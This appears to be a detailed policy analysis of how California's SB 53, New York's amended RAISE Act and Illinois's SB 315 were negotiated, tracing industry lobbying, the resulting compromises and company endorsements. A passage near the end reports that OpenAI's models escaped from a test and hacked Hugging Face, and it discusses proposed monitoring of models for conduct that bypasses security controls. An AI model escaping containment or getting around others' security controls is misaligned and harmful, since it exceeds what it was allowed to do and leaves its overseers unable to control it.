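Lehane argued that California's proposed requirements would duplicate similar ones in the EU code. He also argued that bodies such as CAISI could run tests that a state could not, including ones that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) compared the danger to the effects of California's environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

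The point about testing is sound but has little to do with SB 53, which does not require California to test models. It requires documents and incident reports from companies, which a state office can receive without security expertise. The duplication argument is stronger, because a company would have to prepare similar papers for California and the EU. But nomadsvagabonds objects that the EU code is voluntary and treats public disclosure as largely optional, while SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks. The post misquotes parts of Lehane's letter but describes its central request correctly. It calls that request substitution rather than harmonisation, because California would have stopped enforcing its own rules against any company that accepted another set of rules.

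The final law contains a far narrower deemed-compliance clause. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it is at least as strict as California's rule and aims to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. The California Legislature limited the clause to incident reporting, so a designation would not excuse a company from publishing a framework or a transparency report.

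A developer that signed the EU code and an agreement with CAISI but published no safety framework in California would violate SB 53, whereas Lehane's proposal would have treated it as compliant from the day it signed either document. Neither document qualifies as a substitute under SB 53, because the EU code is not federal and a private testing agreement is not a law, regulation or guidance document. Even if Congress passed a suitable reporting law, a developer could not rely on it until the state office designated it.

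The clause was not in the July text, and the committee first described it in its analysis of the 5 September version, so OpenAI's letter may have prompted it. But the CalChamber coalition had suggested in July that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks, and Wiener said at the September hearing that a single federal rule would be ideal. The committee did not list the clause among its concessions. If legislators were responding to OpenAI, they accepted the idea of recognising other rules but rejected nearly all of its content.

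Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers. Eighteen days later the Appropriations Committee raised the revenue threshold, which fits his request. But he gave no figure, and the privacy committee had adopted a threshold to protect start-ups before he wrote.

### Did large companies get exactly what they wanted?

The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Ars Technica published *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (Edwards, 2025). Edwards correctly pointed out that the law requires companies to disclose their safety practices without requiring safety tests, and that its enforcement is weaker than SB 1047's. These points show that companies preferred SB 53 to the earlier bill, but not that it gave them exactly what they wanted.

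The CalChamber coalition's July letter makes about twelve main requests, depending on how they are counted. Legislators granted five fully or nearly so: the limit on the attorney general, simpler definitions, less detail in published documents, the removal of contractors and the use of system cards. They partly granted two others. The coalition wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also wanted a flexible reporting deadline. The law keeps the 15-day deadline but lets companies amend a report later.

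The other five requests failed:

- coverage based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size;
- a clear statement that developers have no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified;
- redaction of any confidential or proprietary information;
- at least 60 days to cure a violation;
- enforcement against material failures only.

In September the coalition also opposed having whistleblower rules for a single industry, and lost on that too. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all told the hearing on 11 September that they still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee listed nine organisations against the bill, up from six in July, though it warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. By comparison, San Francisco Public Press counted 165 opponents of SB 1047. Most of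 the industry had evidently stopped opposing the bill, but the remaining groups were still asking for amendments, which suggests it didn't give them everything they wanted.

"Big Tech" companies also responded to SB 53 in different ways. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI asked for an exemption that it did not get. Google took no public position. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position, and he said he could not speak for them. They may have been content with the bill, or they may have preferred to leave public opposition to their trade associations.

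Some of the industry's critics also claimed SB 53 as their own success. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* quotes Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California, who called it "a key victory" for the movement to hold technology executives accountable. Haworth's advocacy group had supported the bill and had its own reasons to celebrate. But the late amendments removed the audits and most early warnings of stolen weights, two of the provisions that would have given outsiders the most information about what companies were doing. Companies may well have influenced those two changes, but no published document shows which company, if any, asked for them.

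## How New York's RAISE Act was replaced with California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill. RAISE would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to replace it with a law based on SB 53. By then SB 53 included the changes that California's legislators had made to satisfy its opponents.

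A New York governor has the unusual power to negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed. She can wait until the end of the year, then sign it on condition that legislators pass a chapter amendment, a later bill changing the law, on terms the two sides negotiate in private. On Tuesday 9 December, Hochul sent back a "redline", a marked-up copy of RAISE that crossed out the entire bill sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The two sides reached a deal ten days later.

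Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The stricter June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so it appears to have been in force for eight days.

### The three versions

The redline is not public, so the middle column below relies on people who read it and described it anonymously to Axios, to Dayen of The American Prospect, and to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The other columns follow the public texts of the June bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the amendment.

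| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in the redline |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Count as frontier models if their computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
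| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Safety document | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes the company's approach | Describes "in detail" how the company handles risks |
| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
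| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | No | None reported | Yes, paid for by developers |

### What New York lost

Under the strongest rule in the June bill, a large developer could not release any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the ban as applying when a company's own tests revealed such a risk. The bill's text was broader, and the attorney general could have sued over a release even if the company's tests had found no such risk. Under the amended law, a company can release a model that fails its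 safety tests unless the company's own framework forbids it.

Under the bill, the attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to comply, and could have read its safety protocol almost unredacted. The amendment's matching sections omit both powers. The bill would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure.

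Replacing the training-cost test with a revenue test helps companies that spend heavily but sell little. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, and suggests it may be doing large training runs without any revenue. If such a company passes the computing threshold, it has only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers, and the penalty clause does not cover it.

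Another gap in the June test was that it covered a large model only if the computing for its final training run cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, a rich company could have trained a very powerful model for less than that and not been covered. The amended law has no minimum training cost.

The June bill also had a rule on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model could count as a frontier model once $5 million had been spent on computing, but the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was distilled for $6 million would have had no duties. One of Lapowsky's sources said that dropping the rule "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its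 models by distillation, but the $100 million threshold makes this doubtful. The rule would probably have mattered more for the smaller models that the largest American developers distil from their own large models.

The loss of early warnings is less open to dispute. Under the June bill, a developer had to report stolen model weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. The amended law uses SB 53's narrower definitions, so a developer must report stolen weights only if the theft has caused death or injury. San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the change required copying 12 lines from California's text.

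Gounardes had written the June clause on stolen weights to close what he saw as a loophole in California's approach. His spokesman, Billy Richling, said the senator's office considered a theft by itself "enough of a red flag" to report. The June text also required evidence of increased risk, but a developer could hardly have argued that a hostile government's theft of a frontier model did not meet that requirement.

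Some accounts exaggerate what Hochul removed. Cooley lists an annual independent audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions she cut, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also describes an audit requirement. The bill that passed in June contained neither provision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that earlier drafts had both, so they were removed before the bill reached Hochul.

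The replacement is stricter than the June bill in a few places. It lowers the casualty test from 100 people to more than 50, gives smaller frontier developers some duties, and requires a report with each new model. It also bans false or misleading statements that a company makes carelessly, while the June bill banned only those made knowingly.

### What New York kept and added

Hochul's redline set the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California, but legislators got the 72-hour deadline restored. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) calls this a significant reversal. The win is smaller than it sounds because the faster deadline applies to a much shorter list of incidents. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

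Legislators also changed California's requirement that a company explain how it "approaches" each risk in its safety framework. New York's version says "handles" instead and requires the explanation to be "in detail". This could make a vague framework easier to challenge, though the law still sets no standard for the safeguards.

The new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, may prove more important. It will collect the disclosure statements and fees that New York requires from large developers. Developers must renew their statements every two years, and those that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The office will also publish a report each year, starting in 2028, and may recommend changes to the law.

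According to Cooley, the office can also write regulations and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power that no California agency has under SB 53. It might therefore be able to require some of the early warnings that legislators gave up, although a company could argue in court that the legislature deliberately removed them. New York gave its regulator more discretion than the industry had accepted in California, where legislators dropped the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope.

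The amended RAISE Act has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower rules, so it is weaker on whistleblowing than the California law it copied.

### Who pressed for the change

The campaign against RAISE began before the bill passed. On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and academic institutions that promotes open-source AI, told legislative leaders that the bill was "unworkable". It objected to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, to duties on AI derived from frontier models, and to measuring risk by computing power. City & State (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, circulated a memo opposing the bill in June. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, said on 18 June that the bill would burden businesses, especially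 small ones.

After the bill passed, these groups turned to the governor. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto it. Transformer used state filings and advertising records to trace the American Innovators Network's spending. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) examined the AI Alliance's advertisements. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* gives the figure for Think Big, which is part of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums).

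| Who paid | When | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | 2025, up to October | Lobbying contracts in New York | Over $250,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Late June to October 2025 | Google advertisements against RAISE | Almost $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | June to early August 2025 | Facebook advertisements | $57,000 to almost $70,000 |
| AI Alliance | From 23 November 2025 | Advertisements on Meta's platforms | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 |
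| Think Big | December 2025 | Opposing Bores's campaign for Congress | $118,350 |

The lobbying contracts and some of the Facebook advertisements also covered other AI bills, so the table overstates what the network spent on RAISE alone. Under one contract, the firm J Strategies was to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and to organise petitions and community outreach. Some messages that looked like local opposition may therefore have come from a paid campaign.

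Leading the Future had far more money than these groups, with over $100 million for races across the country. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It announced in November that it would oppose Bores, who was running for Congress, and its first advertisement against him appeared in the week of the redline. By the primary in June 2026, groups linked to two AI companies had spent more than $23 million on messages for and against Bores (WYSU, 2026), though most of that spending came too late to affect the law. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had co-sponsored RAISE without attracting the same attacks.

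The AI companies also lobbied under their own names. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) says that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE. Neither report shows which clauses the companies wanted to change.

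There is little evidence that universities pushed for the rewrite. New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon were among the AI Alliance's members when it ran its advertisements. Field asked several member universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented. There is no public evidence that any of them approved or paid for the campaign. They also had little to gain directly, because the June bill already exempted their academic research.

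### Documented contact and guesses about motive

Some of the companies influenced RAISE long before Hochul did. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies a draft in about autumn 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill. He said some responded with "very substantive engagement", while Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and later spent money against the bill. *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores, sponsor of New York’s AI safety bill* reports that he consulted companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed some provisions as a result. These may have included the audits and whistleblower protections in the early drafts.

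The June bill already contained compromises with firms that had taken part in drafting it, so it does not show what New York would have passed without the firms' involvement. The December changes were a second round of concessions.

There is strong evidence of what the industry generally asked for in that second round, but weak evidence of how the request reached the governor. Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups were urging New York to make RAISE more like SB 53. Dayen writes that a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times the same thing. When Hochul signed the bill, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology and AI lobbyists had negotiated changes bringing it closer to California's law, but did not name the lobbyists or describe any meeting.

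Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Governor Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". He also said he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiation. His account is first-hand evidence of what Hochul's staff demanded of legislators, but he was not present when lobbyists spoke to her staff.

Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election. On 3 October Bores co-hosted an event with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, Tech:NYC's president, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco. San Francisco Public Press attributes both accounts to The New York Times. Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul delayed her decision so that she could collect as much as possible from each side, but they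 offered no direct evidence of her intentions.

Another popular theory is that the attacks on Bores frightened Hochul, who was also facing an election. One person who had read the redline told Lapowsky that their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared her. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation* reports that Bores called the attacks "a message to the governor". Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations did not affect government decisions and that the governor judged bills on their merits.

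The timing only partly supports the theory. The first advertisement appeared in the same week as the redline, probably too late to explain a complete replacement text, though the November announcement came early enough. But Hochul could also see that Newsom had signed SB 53 with little political damage after vetoing a stricter bill. That would have made California's text attractive even without a super PAC's threat.

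### Did the industry write New York's law?

Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, a local trade group, had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's during negotiations with lawmakers, and that Hochul ignored those preferences in her redline. If they are right, the redline was not simply the group's draft, and Hochul went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and nobody has said which wording it preferred. The group had also asked for a law closer to California's, but the two positions are compatible, because a group can want two states' laws to be broadly similar while disliking particular clauses.

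Afterwards, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards clearer expectations for companies operating in several states. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained that the law still added to a patchwork of state rules. The amendments had weakened the law, but some of the network's allies had wanted a veto.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed version. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called having similar laws in the two states "a big step in the right direction", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Their support is evidence that at least some AI companies were open to a New York law. It is weak evidence that they did not influence the rewrite, because companies that had asked for California's terms would also be pleased to get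 them.

The clauses legislators added in the final ten days are harder to attribute to industry drafting. No company is known to have asked for the 72-hour deadline, the tripled fine for repeat violations, the ownership disclosures or the fees. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented such provisions as improvements on California's law but did not mention that the rewrite would remove the release ban.

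Hochul also gave a public reason that did not depend on the companies' interests, saying the law created "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government failed to act. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed it, and a state can more easily answer complaints about conflicting rules if its law matches California's. But avoiding conflicting rules did not require Hochul to copy every weak provision, because a company that complied with a stricter New York law could usually comply with California's as well.

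Public opinion does not explain the weakening either. San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of 79 letters to legislators supported the bill, and it cites polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. The best-supported account is that technology groups asked for California's terms, Hochul's office adopted nearly all of them, and legislators then won back a few of their own. Whether Hochul acted because of the lobbying is unproven.

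### How California's compromises reached New York

San Francisco Public Press calculated that the industry-friendly provisions New York imported match California's text by about 95 percent. That figure covers only the provisions the newspaper had identified as taken from California, not the whole law. The copying is obvious in the amendment's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses SB 53's tests and exclusions, and in the New York State Senate's text, which repeats California's finding about developers' voluntary safety frameworks.

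When a state copies another state's law, it also copies the results of negotiations in which its own residents had no part. For example, California adopted a revenue test after Anthropic suggested one, and Hochul's redline replaced New York's training-cost test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. No public source says that Anthropic asked New York for a revenue test, and it did not need to, because the test came with California's text.

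New York's law, like SB 53, now exempts lawful federal activity. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had requested that exemption for SB 53, and the June version of RAISE did not include it. Looking only at lobbying in Albany would miss the clause's origin.

Copying another state's law also makes lobbying easier. To weaken RAISE directly, its opponents would have had to argue separately against the release ban, the incident rules, the fines and the coverage test. Once SB 53 existed, they could ask New York to be consistent with California, which sounds reasonable and does not reveal which clauses they care about. SB 53 also saved the governor's staff work by giving them a finished draft. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists providing this kind of help, but here California's legislature had already done the drafting.

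When New York copied California's text, it kept the industry's defeats as well as its victories. It adopted the size test that California's trade groups had opposed and, like California, gave developers no period to correct violations. Copying a law therefore carries over the compromise companies reached in the first state, rather than everything they wanted there, unless legislators in the second state reopen it.

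Lapowsky compares the rewrite with technology companies' efforts to spread similar privacy laws from state to state, but notes that a privacy law usually protects only the residents of the state that passes it, so even a weak copy gives people new rights. SB 53 already made the largest developers publish their frameworks, and people in New York could read them. One of Lapowsky's sources therefore saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. That view undersells even the redline, which would have let New York's attorney general punish violations that California ignored. It fits the final law even less, because that law adds a new office and faster reports.

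New York also gained a 24-hour warning for imminent danger when it copied California's text. The June version of RAISE had no such warning, but its 72-hour deadline had led a California committee to add one to SB 53.

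## Company endorsements of the 2026 state laws

A company may endorse a bill because it helped write it, because it expects the bill to pass anyway, or because its interests have changed. Its public statement reads much the same in each case, so it is more useful to compare what the company had asked for earlier with the bill's text at the time of the endorsement. Illinois's SB 315 is the best test among the 2026 laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it within three days of its text appearing, although it required audits, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal had left out.

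### What the Illinois audit requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower rights are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them.

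The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

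Under the Illinois law, skipping the audit is a violation that carries the usual fines. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the company violated the law by breaking its own framework. The law does not require auditors to identify commitments that are too unclear to check, as California's abandoned clause would have.

### How the audit idea reached Illinois

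| Text | Audit duty | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Yearly from 2026 | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| New York RAISE Act, early drafts | Independent audit | Gone before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 text | Yearly from 2030 | Legislators removed it in August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315, first AI text, 11 May 2026 | Yearly from 2027 | Legislators rewrote it within days |
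| Illinois SB 315, final text | Yearly from 2028 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 |

Two accounts of New York's bill do not match its text. Dougherty writes that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the legislature passed an audit requirement that was later dropped in negotiations.

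The idea was at least two years old when Illinois took it up, so legislators did not need a company to suggest it. CSIS found the same duty in a Michigan bill, HB 4668, which was not close to approval in mid-2026.

Illinois legislators looked into the shortage of auditors that had worried California's committee and were more optimistic. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said they had found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work, so they were "comfortable keeping it in the bill" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

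### Who drafted SB 315

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced its entire contents on 11 May 2026. The bill's official introduction date is therefore more than a year earlier than its AI provisions, and falls before disclosure rules were added to SB 53.

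Most of the Illinois law's wording came from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The law also repeats the Working Group's phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" and includes the federal exemption that California's trade groups had requested. Edly-Allen had filed a bill with the same title in February. The synopsis of that bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), lists a public computing cluster called ILCompute, evidently modelled on CalCompute, but no audit.

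Between February and May, Illinois legislators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and negotiated in private. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in these talks. Edly-Allen said she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, but did not say whose they were.

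The text of 11 May had already been negotiated, so it cannot serve as a baseline from before the companies became involved. Their quick endorsements make sense if they had seen the terms in advance. This is evidence that the companies participated, but not that they wrote the bill, since campaigners such as Secure AI were also involved. The amendment carries only Edly-Allen's name and does not identify who proposed the audit.

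There is some evidence that the audit was not the industry's idea. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) describes legislators as pursuing a common standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. It also quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the start-up coalition that had campaigned against RAISE, who complained that the audit broke a principle "we set out at the very beginning", that three states would follow the same framework. If the industry's plan was for Illinois to copy California and New York, the audit departed from it.

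### What the companies had backed earlier

OpenAI's first choice in Illinois appears to have been a very different bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. For example, if a developer that had published both documents carelessly released a model that helped someone kill a hundred people, the victims' families could not have held the developer liable.

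SB 3444 also contained a rule that deemed a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom to recognise the same two routes in August 2025. The pairing is unusual enough to be fairly good evidence that the drafters knew of OpenAI's proposal, and it is closer to a company's request than anything in SB 315.

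In April, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm, according to Fortune (2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called that approach "pretty indefensible", saying it would give developers near-total protection from liability in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill and, according to Gizmodo, backed a competing one, SB 3261.

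WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the April statement, since the shield was the main thing the bill offered developers. SB 315 has no such shield and expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

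Anthropic also compromised, but by supporting SB 315, which was weaker than a bill it had already endorsed. That bill, Didech's HB 4705, would have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children and to maintain child-protection plans for some chatbots. SB 315 requires neither. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support SB 315, which may be true.

### The amendments of May 2026

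Legislators rewrote the audit clause before the Senate voted. Schweikert reports that the amendments followed recommendations and requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, but does not attribute each change to a specific source. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, with the enacted law.

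| Audit rule | 11 May | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Any third party that follows best practices | Relevant expertise; no financial ties |
| Failures to report | Any instance of noncompliance | Material deviations |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking |
| What state officials can see | Everything except what federal law protects | The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details |
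| Publication | Redacted report, no deadline | Redacted report and summary within 30 days |

John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had objected that nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. The rules on expertise and financial ties address that objection and strengthen the audit. However, the redaction rule weakens the audit, because a developer that broke a promise about protecting model weights might now be able to withhold the details from the state office meant to oversee it. Anthropic was the only developer among the four parties, so it had the most obvious reason to want the redaction rule, but Senate Republicans might have asked for it too.

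A change to the deemed-compliance rule is less one-sided. The first version let a company follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's incident-reporting section, but not instead of the rest of the act. The text of 19 May, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, extended this option to the whole act, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent or stricter audits. As in California, the substitutes OpenAI proposed in 2025 would not qualify.

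The 19 May text of the Illinois bill stated that a company was not responsible, as a frontier developer, for versions of its model made by unaffiliated people. California's trade groups had sought a similar concession in 2025 without success. The same passage made those who modify a model responsible for their own versions if they met the definition of a frontier developer. Kudon had warned that small companies adapting large models could be covered this way. On 21 May, the day the Senate passed the bill, Edly-Allen filed an amendment deleting the passage. The start-ups may have wanted it removed even if the big developers did not.

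### What the Illinois endorsements show

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. With those margins, the bill hardly needed OpenAI's or Anthropic's support at the end, although their support may have helped produce the margins. Other industry groups opposed the bill rather than accept it, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. TechNet was still objecting on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

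OpenAI and Anthropic broke with these groups, which is better evidence of their own preferences than joining a consensus would have been. They evidently preferred this bill, including its audits, to a fight over it. Kudon's main complaint was that audits are too expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. This does not explain much of the disagreement, because the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon replied that this would soon not be much money for an AI company.

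Anthropic's published request for independent evaluators came too late to be the source of the Illinois clause. It was one of the proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which appeared in June 2026, after both chambers had passed the bill. The company also wrote there that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

Anthropic's proposal also went further on outside review than the Illinois law the company had just endorsed. If a developer's framework promised one short test for biological risks and the developer ran it, an Illinois auditor would find that the developer had complied. The evaluator in Anthropic's proposal would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports, and could object that the test was too easy.

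OpenAI's description of the Illinois law changed between May and July. In May, its statements to reporters praised rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability but did not mention audits. By 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among three core elements that other states should adopt. Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and against conducting highly technical reviews, which he wanted to leave to federal experts. The Illinois audit fits within those limits because a private firm checks the company's compliance and no state agency tests a model.

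In the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, called the law a playbook for other states and Congress, and the audits its most significant step. She wrote that OpenAI had engaged with policymakers "as the bill took shape", but credited legislators with drafting it. Judging by the public dates, it is at least as likely that OpenAI added audits to its policy proposals because of Illinois as that it got them into the law, though it may have wanted them all along.

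### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On Friday 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team published a LinkedIn post asking California for stricter rules than the state already had. About a month earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post's central passage. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls", which fairly describes what its own models had done. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

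The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* treats OpenAI's position as a reversal, as do other news reports. OpenAI did change its position, but its public record on SB 53 was less hostile than the headline suggests. OpenAI (2024) formally opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, but its 2025 letter to Newsom asked for a way to avoid state rules rather than for their defeat.

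OpenAI's interests had changed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company was already adding such safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Once a company has taken a precaution, a law that requires its rivals to do the same becomes more attractive. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after the cybersecurity incidents.

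Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point to Newsom in 2025, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. The risk depends on which developers the duties cover. If legislators confined them to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold, they would fall on OpenAI's biggest competitors and spare most start-ups.

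The proposed duty to monitor models would help a company notice an escape, but the company might still not have to report it unless legislators also changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

The post appeared ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, which left almost no time to amend SB 53, and no amendment is known to have followed. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, in September the legislators who wrote the three state laws instead asked the companies for an agreement that would take effect immediately while governments caught up.

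OpenAI endorsed four other California bills on 9 September. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, one would create a framework for independent safety assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors. The bills were already awaiting Newsom's decision, so the endorsements might have affected whether he signed them, but not what they contained.

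### SB 1119 and the ballot measure

One of the four bills, SB 1119, concerned children's use of companion chatbots. OpenAI (2026) had already written to Newsom in support of it on 28 August. In the letter, the company welcomed provisions including age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising, and described a ChatGPT service for teenagers that already had several of these features. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had similarly said that it already did some of what the bill required.

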